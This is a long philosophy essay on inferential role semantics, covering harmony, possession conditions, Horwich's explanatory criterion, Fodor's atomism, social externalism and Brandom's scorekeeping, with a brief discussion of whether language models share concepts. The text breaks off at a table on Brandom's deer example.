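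Belnap also wanted a logical word's rules to fix a single meaning, which gives a test for whether two speakers mean the same thing by a logical word. Suppose a German speaker uses "und" with the same rules as the farmer's "and", and we put both words into one language. From "A and B" we can infer A and B separately, and the introduction rule for "und" then gives us "A und B". We can get from "A und B" to "A and B" in the same way. This shows, without a dictionary, that the two words are interchangeable in inference. However, we had to assume that A and B meant the same to both speakers, so the test can compare their logical words only after the rest of their language has been matched.

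A drawback of conservativeness is that it depends on what else is in the language. Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, where the arrow means "if ... then", doesn't contain "not", but to prove it with the standard rules, we need the classical rules for "not" as well as those for "if". Adding the classical "not" to a language that has only the standard rules for "if" is therefore not conservative. The test doesn't settle whether "not" is defective or the rules for "if" were incomplete.

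Michael Dummett developed Gentzen's remark into a different restriction, which he called harmony. A word's elimination rules should allow us to infer neither more nor less from a sentence than its introduction rules justify. Two tests make this precise:

- **Reduction.** If we introduce the word and then immediately eliminate it, we must be able to reach the same conclusion without the detour. With "and", the detour starts from A and B, passes through "A and B" and ends with, say, A. We had A at the start, so we can cut the detour out. With "tonk", the detour starts from A and ends with B, and when we cut it out we have no way to reach B.
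- **Expansion.** If we start from a sentence containing the word, the elimination rules must give us enough to put it back together. From "A and B" we can infer A and B, and from these we can infer "A and B" again.

The reduction test excludes elimination rules that are too strong, and the expansion test excludes those that are too weak. Suppose a word has the introduction rule for "and" but only the elimination rule that lets us infer A. It passes the reduction test, since the detour only returns A, which we already had. But it fails the expansion test, because we can't recover B and so can't rebuild the original sentence.

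Dummett thought that rules should be in harmony because of what he called the Fundamental Assumption, that if we can establish a sentence with a logical word as its main connective, we can do so by an argument that ends with that word's introduction rule. This looks doubtful for "or". At dusk, a farmer may see that the animal by the henhouse is a fox or a dog without being able to establish which. Another reason for harmony is that logic should be innocent, meaning that it shouldn't let us prove claims about foxes, for example, that we couldn't prove without it. That reason is stronger, but it applies only to logic, so it gives us no ground to expect the rules for other words to be in harmony.

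Harmony also seems to exclude too much. The standard introduction rule for "not" lets us infer "not A" when assuming A leads to a contradiction. This justifies only inferring a contradiction from A together with "not A". But classical logicians also infer A from "not not A", which the introduction rule doesn't justify. Dummett and other intuitionists, who reject this step, concluded that the classical rule was at fault. Murzi and Steinberger reply that the classical rules are as harmonious as the intuitionist ones if we treat denying a sentence as a basic act, separate from asserting its negation, and give rules for both assertion and denial. This makes classical "not" harmonious, but it also suggests that harmony depends as much on how we write the rules as on the word.

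### Rejecting a rule and still understanding the word

So far we have asked which rules could define a word. Does a thinker have to follow those rules in order to have the concept? For "if", the obvious rule is modus ponens, which takes us from A and "If A, then B" to B. Vann McGee argued in 1985 that it has exceptions. His best-known example concerns the American presidential election of 1980, in which Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind:

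1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Suppose a voter gives Reagan a 75% chance of winning, Carter 24% and Anderson 1%. Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans in the race, so she can be certain of the first premise, that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. She should think the second premise, that a Republican will win, is 76% likely. But Anderson wins in only 1 in 25 of the cases where Reagan loses, so she should reject the conclusion that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will, and expect Carter to win in those cases. McGee concluded that modus ponens can fail when the "then" part of a conditional is itself a conditional.

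Timothy Williamson objects to the inferentialist claim that everyone who understands a word must accept a certain inference. McGee is an expert on conditionals, and it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand "if", even if his example conceals a fallacy. Williamson thinks we can find or invent such a person for any rule and any word: an expert who understands the word by any ordinary standard but rejects the rule because of some theory, perhaps a bad one.

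Williamson argues that a person can understand even "Every vixen is a vixen" without accepting it. His 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy* describes a man called Peter, who believes that "Every F is G" can be true only if there is at least one F. Peter also believes a conspiracy theory on which foxes don't exist, so he rejects the sentence. But he discusses his reasons in fluent English, and it is hard to name a word in the sentence that he fails to understand. According to Williamson, words belong to a public language, and to understand them fully a person only has to take full part in the practice of using them, without agreeing with everyone else about any particular inference.

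This argument leaves much of inferentialism intact because, as Murzi and Steinberger point out, it concerns what a person must do to understand a word, not what gives the word its meaning. Modus ponens might help to fix the meaning of "if" in English because English speakers generally follow it, even though McGee makes exceptions. But an inferentialist who says this can no longer test whether McGee has the concept IF by looking at the inferences he accepts, and being able to test for concepts this way was a large part of the theory's appeal.

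Boghossian replies that McGee does understand "if" but means something slightly different by it. For "and", Williamson describes a deviant logician, Simon, who rejects the step from "A and B" to A, but Boghossian argues in *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* that this is not an intelligible counterexample.

Murzi and Steinberger object that the reply about McGee relies on each speaker having a private language, which Williamson denies. They offer a version of the reply that he would find harder to dismiss. Ordinary speakers defer to experts, so someone who makes a mistake with "if" but is willing to be corrected can still share the common meaning. But experts help set the standards that others defer to. When an intuitionist and a classical logician disagree about "not", it is natural to say that they follow different standards and so understand the word differently.

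If this reply is right and McGee means something different by "if", then he and Williamson aren't disagreeing about modus ponens, and the Old Hat objection to holism applies to logic too. Murzi and Steinberger accept that rival logicians would be disagreeing about how to interpret the English words "not" and "or", but leave open whether this is tolerable.

Belnap's test for shared words makes it harder to defend the reply that the intuitionist and the classical logician mean different things by "not". Suppose we put both words into one language. If the intuitionist's "not A" holds, then assuming A leads to a contradiction, so the classical introduction rule gives us the classical "not A". By the same reasoning, the classical "not A" gives us the intuitionist's. The two words are therefore interchangeable, and the intuitionist must accept the inference from "not not A" to A that she wanted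 to reject. She can avoid this only by refusing to use her rules in arguments that contain the classical word. So two experts can use a word differently even though the rules they share make it the same word.

A more promising reply relaxes the connection between understanding and assent. Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, argue that Williamson defeats only the strictest version, on which a person understands a word if and only if they accept a particular claim. His recipe deals with one rule at a time. It may show that someone could reject any one of the rules for "and" and still understand the word, but it doesn't follow that they could reject them all. An inferentialist could require a thinker to accept enough of the rules. She would then have to say how many are enough, but this is a much smaller problem for "and", which has only three short rules, than it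 was for "vixen".

She might also appeal to what people are inclined to infer, rather than what they say they accept. McGee is presumably still inclined to use modus ponens when he isn't thinking about elections, and Christopher Peacocke's account of AND likewise appeals to inferences that a thinker finds compelling. Williamson answers that even basic dispositions can disappear. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he describes a beginner in mathematics who is at first tempted by a certain mistake and gradually stops being tempted. A determined enough theorist might lose the inclination to use modus ponens in the same way. It is less clear that someone who had lost every inclination to use any of the rules for "and" would still have the concept, and the mathematical example doesn't show that they would.

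### From "and" to "vixen" and "red"

We can write rules for "vixen" that have the same form as those for "and". The introduction rule lets us infer "x is a vixen" from "x is female" and "x is a fox", and the elimination rules let us infer each of those from "x is a vixen". These rules are in harmony. If we add the farmer's inference to "x lives near my barn" as another elimination rule, they are no longer in harmony, because that conclusion goes beyond what the introduction rule justifies.

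Harmony falls short of the criterion we wanted, because we can restore it in two ways. We can drop the inference about the barn, or keep it and add "x lives near my barn" to the conditions for calling something a vixen. The two sets of rules are equally harmonious and conservative. So we can use harmony to show that the farmer's inferences can't all be definitional, but not to decide which of them to give up.

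The rules also don't explain "fox", which has no short list of rules of its own. The farmer recognises foxes by their tails, their tracks and the state of her henhouse, and she could add to these signs indefinitely. None of them guarantees a fox, and from "fox" she infers things she couldn't infer from the signs alone, such as that the animal bears live young. Murzi and Steinberger cite an example from Robert Brandom, who counts the inference from "This burns with a white flame" to "This is magnesium" as part of the meaning of "magnesium". A chemist will then infer the substance's atomic number. Together these inferences lead from the colour of a flame to the structure of an atom, with no mention of magnesium in the premise or the conclusion. That would be a serious fault in a logical word, but it is a large part of what makes the concept of magnesium useful. If we required harmony of such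 concepts, we would lose most of science, but if we don't, we have no way to exclude the barn.

"Red" raises the problem of perception. On Brandom's account, having the concept RED requires inferences such as those from "This is crimson" to "This is red" and from "This is red" to "This is coloured". But "blue" has the same pattern of inferences, with "navy" in place of "crimson", so the pattern doesn't distinguish the two colours. Inferentialists therefore add what Wilfrid Sellars called language-entry rules, which connect words to perception. A rule that tells us to say "red" when we see something red can't explain what "red" means, because the rule itself uses the word. The rule could instead require speakers to say "red" when light of certain wavelengths reaches their eyes. But a colour-blind man who can't reliably tell red from green by looking would fail this test, although he knows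 that ripe tomatoes are red, that crimson is a shade of red, and that he needs help to pick out a red coat.

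## Inferences a thinker must find compelling, or that explain the rest

Harmony is a property of a set of rules, and the farmer's rules for "vixen" can be harmonious whether or not they include the one about the barn. To choose between the two sets, we might look at how she draws each inference. Christopher Peacocke selects the inferences that a thinker must find compelling without working them out from anything else. Paul Horwich selects those whose acceptance explains the rest of what she does with the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes both as naturalists, who start from what thinkers actually do. An observer might therefore be able to apply their criteria before knowing what a thinker's words mean, which is necessary to avoid Quine's circle.

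### Possession conditions

Peacocke's 1992 book *A Study of Concepts* rests on the principle that there is no more to a concept than a correct account of grasping it determines. To say which concept something is, we say what a thinker must do to possess it. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the form that such an account takes, which comes to this:

> F is the one concept C such that, necessarily, a thinker possesses C if and only if she meets condition A(C).

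A(C) is the possession condition. It describes what the thinker does with C, and because C is a variable, the description can avoid using the concept it is meant to identify. Only one concept may satisfy the condition, so a condition that both RED and BLUE satisfied would identify neither.

For conjunction, the condition concerns three transitions: from p and q to pCq, from pCq to p, and from pCq to q. These are the usual rules for "and" with the word left blank. A thinker has the concept if she finds the transitions "primitively compelling", and does so because they have these forms. Peacocke explains the phrase in three clauses:

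1. She finds the transition compelling.
2. She doesn't find it compelling because she has inferred it from other premises or principles.
3. To possess the concept, she doesn't need to treat the transition's correctness as answerable to anything else.

We can write a condition for VIXEN on the same model, using the transitions from "x is a female fox" to "x is C" and back. Peacocke's criterion, unlike harmony, excludes the farmer's inference to "lives near my barn". She may find it compelling, but it rests on her memories of the dens, and its correctness depends on where the foxes live now. The inference to "mammal" probably fails the second clause too, since she reached it through her belief that foxes are mammals. At most, it belongs in the condition for FOX.

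The third clause is awkward, however, because it mentions what a thinker needs in order to possess the concept, which is what the condition was supposed to tell us. For the barn, we asked instead whether the farmer in fact treats the inference as answerable to evidence. That version of the clause is more useful because an observer can investigate it. Ludwig also notes that the three clauses explain "primitively" but not "compelling".

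Peacocke adds a "determination theory", which says how a possession condition fixes what the concept refers to. The concept's semantic value, meaning its contribution to the truth of thoughts, is whatever makes the listed transitions correct. For conjunction, it is the truth function on which the three transitions never lead from truths to a falsehood. "Tonk" has no such function, because when A is true and B is false, the introduction rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. According to *Truly Understood*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Peacocke, he came to give truth and reference an even larger part in explaining what it is to grasp a concept.

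RED needs a different kind of condition, because a thinker applies it to what she sees. When an object looks red to her in conditions she takes to be normal, she must be disposed to believe "that is C" because of how it looks. To avoid using the concept of red here, Peacocke describes the look by a property of the part of her visual field where the object appears. He calls this property red′, and a creature's experience can have it even if the creature has no concept of red. The thinker must also be disposed to apply C to objects she isn't looking at if she believes they have whatever physical property makes things look this way.

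This condition separates RED from BLUE, which inferences among colour words alone could not do. It also implies that the colour-blind man has not fully mastered RED. We could say that he has the concept in a secondary way, by relying on people who can see the colour, but then the condition describes only one of two ways of having RED. A system that has never had visual experience could have it only in the secondary way. Ludwig points out that "correct" must mean something weaker here than it does for conjunction. An experience can give a thinker good reason to believe that a coat is red without guaranteeing that it is.

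### What belongs in the condition

In *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book, Fodor complains that Peacocke proposes many possession conditions but says very little about how to choose what goes into them. Someone who has the concepts DOG and DOG BATH may find it compelling to infer "bath for dogs" from "dog bath". But a person could have DOG without ever having thought about dog baths. So an inference can involve a concept and be compelling without being required for having that concept.

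The closest thing to a general principle that Fodor finds is a test for telling concepts apart. Two concepts are distinct if replacing one with the other turns some thought that could not be informative into one that could. A person who knows that dogs are animals might still be surprised to learn that barkers are animals, so DOG and BARKER are distinct, even if all and only dogs bark.

He thinks the test counts too many concepts as distinct. Nobody would wonder whether John understands that bachelors are bachelors, but somebody might wonder whether John understands that bachelors are unmarried men. By the test, BACHELOR and UNMARRIED MAN are therefore distinct, although they are the same concept if any two are. In his other example, Jones blew himself up because he didn't know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. We could reply that Jones didn't fully understand one of the words,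 but that reply relies on the notion of full understanding, which a possession condition was meant to define.

Verdejo (2013), in *The Rationalist Reply to Fodor's Analyticity and Circularity Challenge*, tries to turn the test into a selection criterion. For each concept, he collects the thoughts containing it that a rational person with the concept would accept if the question arose. The inference from "That is Hesperus" to "That is a heavenly body" qualifies, but the one to "That is Phosphorus" doesn't, because a rational person may not know that the two names stand for the same planet. The barn inference also fails, because a rational person can have the concept VIXEN and doubt the inference.

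But if Williamson's Peter, who rejects even "Every vixen is a vixen", is rational and has VIXEN, the criterion may select no inferences. Verdejo distinguishes mistakes that a person can make while having a concept from mistakes that show the person lacks it. John Dalton's inference from "This is an atom" to "This is indivisible" is of the first kind, and inferring "This lives in the African veld" from "This is a carburettor" is of the second. The distinction is real, but to apply it to Peter we first have to decide which concepts he has, and we were supposed to use the list of inferences to decide that.

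### The acceptance that explains the rest

Horwich's criterion depends on what explains our use of a word, rather than on what a rational person would accept. He observes that we accept many sentences containing any given word, and that our acceptance of a few of them explains why we accept the rest. This explanatory core is the word's basic acceptance property, which Horwich says constitutes its meaning. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* describes the property as non-intentional, meaning that we can specify it without saying what anything means or represents. For "red", it is roughly the disposition to apply the word to a surface one is looking at when and only when the surface is clearly red. For "bachelor", Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reflections on Meaning* gives the example of accepting "The bachelors are the unmarried men".

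The matching hypothesis for "vixen" is that the farmer uses the word as she does because she accepts "The vixens are the female foxes". Together with her belief that foxes are mammals, this explains why she says that vixens are mammals. Together with her memories of female foxes behind the barn, it explains why she expects vixens there. It also explains why she uses the word for a female fox in a zoo but not for a male that sleeps against the barn wall.

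Her acceptance of "Vixens live near my barn" explains where she looks for vixens, but not what she says about the animal in the zoo or the male by the wall. The two acceptances therefore differ in explanatory priority, and we can test the difference by changing her beliefs. She can give up the sentence about the barn and go on classifying animals as before. But if we could convince her that some female foxes aren't vixens, her classifications would change, and so would most of what she infers from the word.

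The method is less decisive for "fox". She recognises foxes by sight and by their tracks, accepts corrections from zoologists, and assumes that foxes share an underlying nature. Horwich holds that our use of "water" stems from our accepting that something is water if and only if it has the same underlying nature as the stuff in seas and rivers. A similar account of "fox" would not fit a child who knows foxes only from picture books, because such a child has never thought about their underlying nature. Horwich has to treat such speakers as exceptions, whose use depends on deferring to other people.

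*Horwich on Meaning and Use* objects that meanings of this kind don't explain use in the way common sense expects, but concludes that it is too early to require theories of meaning to meet that expectation. Even if the objection succeeds, accepting one sentence can still explain accepting another, and that is all we need to select the inferences that fix a concept.

Georges Rey uses a similar idea to defend analyticity. Most people who know the word "vixen" agree that a male vixen is impossible, and that no discovery about foxes could produce one. Bradley Rives, who wrote his dissertation under Rey, reports in *Concepts* (Rives, 2005) that Rey and Horwich both took such intuitions to be best explained by constitutive connections among concepts. Rives defends the view that the analytic/synthetic distinction belongs to explanatory psychology. On this view, we posit the distinction because of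 what it explains, much as linguists posit rules of grammar to explain which sentences sound wrong. We don't have to define "analytic" first in terms that Quine would accept, just as linguists don't have to define "noun" first. The intuitions are evidence for the constitutive connections, and a better explanation of the intuitions would count against those connections.

### Fodor's charge of circularity

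In *Having Concepts*, Fodor argues that Peacocke's condition for conjunction presupposes the concept it is meant to explain. An English speaker finds it compelling to infer "John swims" from "John swims and Mary swims". Fodor says this is surely because she knows that "and" expresses conjunction, and anyone who knows that already has the concept.

Peacocke requires the thinker to find such transitions compelling because of their form. This may seem to avoid the problem, since she could respond to the form without knowing what "and" means. Fodor replies that the requirement fails whether the form is a cause or a reason. If the form only has to cause her acceptance, the condition is too weak. A reflex or a rare disease might lead someone to accept "A and B" exactly when she accepts both A and B, and Fodor denies that this would give her the concept.

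If the form has to be her reason, she must recognise it. The logical form of a sentence is what remains when we replace everything except the logical words with letters, so recognising the form of "A and B" requires understanding "and". Syntactic form is only the arrangement of the symbols. That arrangement can't make the inference from "A and B" to A valid, because "A or B" has the same arrangement and doesn't entail A.

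He makes a parallel argument about perception. Triangles are exactly the closed three-sided figures, so a person who sorts out the triangles may be going by their sides and not their angles. We couldn't tell which she was using even if we saw how she sorted every possible figure. Her sorting shows that she has the concept TRIANGLE only if she sorts by applying that concept, which she can do only if she already has it.

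Verdejo replies that some circles are harmless. Economists can calculate a country's gross domestic product from its total spending, its total income or the value of its output, so each quantity helps to explain the others. Likewise, a single account may explain both what a concept is and what it takes to have it. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the argument about reasons. Verdejo's response to that argument is that his account explains having a concept in general by what it is for a rational person to have it, which is a narrower notion. Even if it is narrower, it still involves having the same concept, so the account is still circular.

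A better reply is that the form only has to be a cause, provided we say more about how it works. Verdejo mentions that other philosophers have answered Fodor with accounts based on dispositions. If conjunctivitis affects only sentences about swimming, or if its victim never acts on the conjunctions she accepts, she does seem to lack the concept. But if it affects any two sentences, including ones she has never heard, and she packs both a torch and an umbrella when she accepts "It is dark and it is raining", it is hard to say what she is missing. She responds to the structure of her thoughts without having to think about that structure, so the account doesn't presuppose that she already had the concept.

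Fodor also concedes that the rules for "and" may well fix what the word means. He denies only that they specify what it takes to have the concept, which in his view is just the ability to think conjunctive thoughts. If he is right, Peacocke's principle is wrong, because it makes the nature of a concept depend on what it takes to grasp that concept. But an inferentialist who only wants to know whether two concepts are the same could still compare their rules.

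### Constitutive or merely entrenched

A follower of Quine can accept all these facts about the farmer and deny that any of them concern meaning. On this view, the farmer finds some inferences compelling because they rest on beliefs she would be very reluctant to give up. For example, she finds the inference from "x is a fox" to "x had parents" obvious, doesn't remember working it out and has never thought of it as open to question. As far as an observer can tell, this inference meets Peacocke's three clauses as well as the one from "vixen" to "female" does, but having parents is hardly part of what "fox" means.

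The clauses may also exclude inferences that many people would expect to count. Hilary Putnam pointed out that dogs could turn out to be robots from Mars. Fodor concludes that someone in that situation could fully grasp DOG without finding the inference to "animal" compelling, and he suspects that no substantive inference is compulsory for DOG.

Explanatory priority handles the inference about parents better. The farmer accepts that inference because she thinks that foxes are animals and that animals have parents, and it explains little else about how she uses "fox". There is also some evidence that entrenchment alone doesn't determine which inferences fix a concept. In 1956, Paul Grice and Peter Strawson distinguished claims we can't believe from claims we can't understand. If someone tells the farmer that a laboratory has built a vixen from chemicals, she won't believe it, but she will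 know what he is claiming. If he tells her that the vixen is male, she will ask what he means by "vixen". She may be equally sure that he is wrong in both cases, so her certainty doesn't explain the difference.

Fodor can explain the difference without analyticity. Verdejo notes that Fodor appeals to Putnam's idea that some words have only one criterion. The only way to tell whether an animal is a vixen is to find out whether it is a female fox. Because no other test could outweigh this one, we can't imagine a vixen that fails it. There are many tests for being a fox, and we can imagine any of them turning out to be misleading.

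Rey's explanation and Putnam's make different predictions. Suppose vets discover a genetic marker that all known vixens have and no other animal has, and people get used to identifying vixens by it. If Putnam is right, "male vixen" should gradually stop sounding like nonsense, because an animal could now pass one test for being a vixen and fail the other. If Rey is right, it should keep sounding like nonsense as long as people keep the same concept. But if the intuition faded, Rey's defenders could say that people had replaced the old concept with a new one, and a Quinean would ask how that differs from changing their minds about vixens. The result would therefore count against Rey only if his defenders had said beforehand what else would have to change if people had replaced the concept.

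Verdejo proposes a more direct check, looking for people who reasonably count as having a concept but don't make the inferences that supposedly constitute it. This again relies on a prior judgement about who has the concept. That may be tolerable for "vixen", because ordinary speakers largely agree about who understands the word, but nobody has comparable judgements about a system whose words are still uninterpreted.

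### The same use on different bases

Explanatory priority makes sharing a concept depend on why people use a word as they do, so two people may use a word the same way without sharing a concept. The farmer learned "vixen" from a definition. Suppose her neighbour learned it by seeing small, narrow-faced foxes with their cubs, and only later concluded that these were exactly the female foxes. Both now accept "The vixens are the female foxes", but for him it is a conclusion drawn from other uses of the word. If his old way of recognising vixens still explains those uses, the two have different basic acceptance properties, and by Horwich's criterion they mean different things by "vixen".

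One reply is that the difference would show in cases they haven't met yet. If a vet finds that some of the small, narrow-faced foxes are male, the farmer will say that those animals were never vixens, and the neighbour will say that some vixens are male. They used the word alike only because no such case had come up, and it seems reasonable to say that they had slightly different concepts all along. The neighbour may also have changed over the years. What explains his use now matters more than how he first learned the word, and if he would give the farmer's answer, the definition now explains his use.

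This reply doesn't cover two people who would agree in every possible case but for different reasons, as people who sort triangles in the two different ways would. Whether they share a concept depends on how finely we describe the explanation. At a fine enough level of detail, no two brains produce the same sentence in the same way, so explanatory priority would make shared concepts as rare as holism does.

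Peacocke answers by limiting which explanations count. He says a possession condition concerns a person's reasons, not what happens inside her nervous system. He accepts that the same concept can have different mental representations in different people. Rives rejects this limit because psychologists explain much of what people do by processes that nobody would call reasons. On David Marr's theory of vision, for example, seeing an object depends on calculations that most people have never heard of. A theory of concepts that serves psychology may need to mention such processes.

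Each position has a drawback when we compare systems that are built differently. With Peacocke's limit, two systems with different mechanisms can share a concept, but his criterion applies only to systems that have reasons, and we must be able to tell what those reasons are. Without the limit, we can test any system whose acceptances we can change one at a time, by seeing which changes alter the rest of its use. But neither Horwich's criterion nor Rey's settles how far two explanations may differ before the systems no longer share a concept.

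## Reference or social norms in place of selected inferences

Peacocke and Horwich hold that some of a thinker's own inferences fix a concept, so they have to say how alike two thinkers must be to share one. Fodor avoids this problem by identifying a concept by what it refers to, so people can share it however much their inferences differ. Robert Brandom also avoids it, by locating content in the inferences that public norms make correct rather than in those each person actually draws.

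### A lawful connection to vixens

Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, divides the position Fodor called informational atomism into two claims. Informational semantics is the claim that a concept's content consists entirely in lawful relations between the mind and the world. Conceptual atomism is the claim that lexical concepts, roughly those we express with a single word, have no internal structure. On this view, the farmer's concept VIXEN has its content because a law connects the property of being a vixen with her thinking VIXEN, and the concept doesn't contain FEMALE or FOX.

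Something has to sustain that connection, and beliefs and inferences can. The farmer thinks VIXEN when she sees a narrow-faced fox with cubs, and the zoologist does when a blood test identifies a vixen. Their different beliefs can connect them both to vixens, just as two people can measure the same temperature with different thermometers. If the farmer identifies vixens partly by their living near her barn, that belief is a poor guide, but it still connects her to vixens.

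The atomist still has to explain why the farmer is wrong when a dog at dusk makes her think VIXEN. Fodor's answer was that the dog has this effect only because it looks like a vixen, and vixens already have it. If vixens stopped making her think VIXEN, such dogs would stop too, but if she learned to recognise the dogs, vixens would still have the effect. The dogs' connection to the thought depends on the vixens' connection and not the other way round, so the vixens' connection fixes the content. This gives Fodor a principled way to call the thought a mistake, provided there are facts about what would happen in each case.

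Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, accept the consequence that "tree" could mean what it does in a language without sentences, where nobody could infer anything from it. Another consequence is that, if VIXEN has no parts, a child can't acquire it by combining FEMALE and FOX. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* notes that Fodor took all lexical concepts to be innate.

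### Sharing concepts by sharing a language

Social externalists, following Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, hold that a word's meaning in a community helps fix the content of the concept each member expresses with it. In Burge's 1979 example, a man believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is mistaken, and his doctor can correct him. If his concept covered thighs as well, he would have made no mistake.

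Putnam and Burge explained this by the man's deference to experts. Fodor and Ruth Millikan pointed out that other people can also serve as instruments for detecting things. A man who can't recognise a curlew's call may have a friend who says "curlew" whenever she hears it. Her reports then make his thoughts vary with the presence of curlews.

An argument about a medical chatbot, published when GPT-3 was a leading language model, extends this to machines. Its premise is that what a system represents depends on the job that shaped it. The chatbot exchanges only text with its users, but it needs information about their skin to recommend treatment, so some of its internal states plausibly represent skin. GPT-3's job was to continue texts, and information about words is enough for that. It answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, but it could have done so by representing which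 sentences are common, without representing the facts they describe.

The chatbot must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that an ankle is swollen and that a rash is red, it must be able to represent that the ankle is red and the rash is swollen. If it can do this, its use of public words can fix what its concepts refer to. For example, if it calls a mark from a marker pen a tattoo and changes how it uses "tattoo" after the user corrects it, it is deferring much as the man with arthritis does.

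Deference is supposed to work for people with incomplete understanding, and lack of experience is one way for understanding to be incomplete. So the fact that a chatbot has never seen red or had a headache does not by itself show that it cannot defer. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had not fully mastered RED by Peacocke's condition, but she certainly understood English and could understand the sentence "Rashes are typically red".

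The contrast with language models is now harder to maintain, because developers build chatbots by training language models further on people's judgements of their answers. Under the argument, a function counts if it shaped the system. This training shapes a model to give useful answers about rashes as well as to produce probable text, so the argument may now apply to systems like those it originally excluded.

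A more basic objection is that a system may produce a word without using it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that a community's conventions fix the literal meanings of its words, but concludes that a language model's outputs have no meaning. If that is right, the correction about "tattoo" changes what the chatbot writes without giving it a concept of tattoos. Social externalism explains what the users of a word share, but it can't settle this dispute because it doesn't explain what makes something a user.

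### One referent and two concepts

Reference alone doesn't distinguish all the concepts we need to distinguish. In an example from Times Higher Education's *Lessons in Mentalese* (1998), a review of Fodor's book *Concepts*, Lois Lane believes that Superman adores groundhogs and that Clark Kent loathes woodchucks. Superman is Clark Kent, and groundhogs are woodchucks. If concepts with the same reference were always the same concept, she would believe that one man both adores and loathes the same animals. But she isn't irrational; she just doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

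Fodor could say that Lois has two mental symbols for the same man, which explains why she doesn't notice the conflict. But a colleague who doesn't know the secret either also has two symbols, and all four refer to the same man, so we can't use reference to tell which of his symbols matches her concept of Superman. Molder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, argues that Fodor leaves out the cognitive significance of concepts, which differs between Lois's two ways of thinking about the man.

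Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, distinguish one concept from two by how a person's thoughts connect with one another. Suppose you see a photograph of Emmanuel Macron, think that he is young for a president, and wonder whether he is shorter than Napoleon. Both thoughts are obviously about the same man. You can't seriously doubt this while you are thinking them, and no evidence could make you more certain. Now suppose you suspect that Macron is an Emmanuel you knew as a child. You might find convincing evidence, but you would still have to find out that they are the same person. The Schroeters call the link in the first case the appearance of de jure sameness. Lois's thoughts about Superman are linked to each other in this way but not to her thoughts about Clark Kent, so she has two concepts.

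The Schroeters suggest that the mind produces these links automatically by filing information together. When someone says "Macron", a listener adds what she hears to her own file on him without first working out whom the speaker means. Chains of such links run from person to person and back through time, and form what they call a representational tradition. The farmer and the zoologist are in the same tradition because they and others use "vixen" in conversation, and they don't have to agree on any particular inference.

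A tradition can go astray, however. In a story told by the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo mistakenly took it to refer to the island. The links run unbroken from the early speakers to us, but we aren't talking about the same place. The Schroeters therefore give three conditions for two uses to express the same concept, in the strict sense that requires a constant reference:

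1. A continuous chain of these links connects the uses.
2. The understanding and history behind the uses don't differ so much that no single interpretation fits both.
3. The interests that the tradition serves require one referent throughout.

The early and late uses of "Madagascar" meet the first condition but not the second.

Even these conditions aren't sufficient. In a case from Saul Kripke, Peter has heard of a pianist and a politician, both called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. Each of his two files meets all three conditions for matching the public concept. But the files aren't linked to each other, so they count as two concepts. Both would then be identical to the public concept but not to each other, which is impossible. The Schroeters accept the objection and say that a further condition must rule out such splits, but they don't formulate it. They also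 concede that there may be no exact moment when a drifting word changes its reference. They compare the sharp boundaries in their theory to the ideal gas laws' assumption that molecules are points, which is false but useful.

The second condition still requires some selection, because we have to decide which differences in understanding matter. The Schroeters decide by asking what the tradition is for. With "free will", for example, we would ask whether people call actions free mainly to explain what caused them or mainly to assign praise and blame. But this selects what matters for the tradition as a whole, so individual thinkers don't have to accept a particular list of inferences. That makes it easier for people to share concepts than it is on Peacocke's account.

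Under the first condition, two systems with no common history of communication can't share a concept, however similar they are. Two networks trained on English text may both belong to the tradition of using "vixen", if a network can belong to a tradition at all.

### Keeping score in a conversation

Brandom keeps the idea that inferences fix content, but he means the inferences people ought to draw. Someone who asserts a sentence commits herself to what follows from it, and others may ask whether she is entitled to that commitment. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. As people talk, they track one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

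We can't tell from norms alone which inferences are constitutive. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, considers a test from Wilfrid Sellars that selects the inferences that would still hold if things were different. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would melt at 1083.4 °C. But if I put a nickel in my pocket, it wouldn't become copper. So by this test, the concept COPPER includes the inference from being copper to melting at that temperature, but not the inference from being in my pocket to being copper. The test also keeps the farmer's inference from being a vixen to being a mammal and excludes her inference to living near her barn, because a vixen in the next valley would be a mammal but wouldn't live near her barn.

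Sellars's test also admits every law of nature about vixens, including laws that nobody has discovered. Brandom accepts that whenever we correct our beliefs about the laws, our concepts change too. Fodor and Lepore reply that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water surely discovered something about water, and didn't change the subject. They also doubt that the test works, since a train due at six would have arrived by now had it been on time, but nobody thinks that this helps to constitute the concept TRAIN.

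Brandom considers Sellars's approach viable, but in his own theory he follows Quine in rejecting the analytic/synthetic distinction and counts every correct inference toward a concept's content. That brings back the problem of how people with different beliefs can understand each other. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, quotes Brandom's admission that we "will never have exactly the same commitments".

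Brandom's example is a person who wants to shoot a deer and mistakes a horse for one. Suppose he says to the farmer at dusk, "That deer by the wall is limping." She knows that the animal is her neighbour's horse. To understand him, she has to work out what follows from his remark in two ways:

| | Given the hunter's beliefs | Given the farmer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What the animal is | a deer | a horse |
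| Who owns it | nobody | her neighbour |
| What his remark reports | a deer is limping | the neighbour's horse is limping |
| What happens if he shoots it | he gets some venison | he kills the neighbour's horse |

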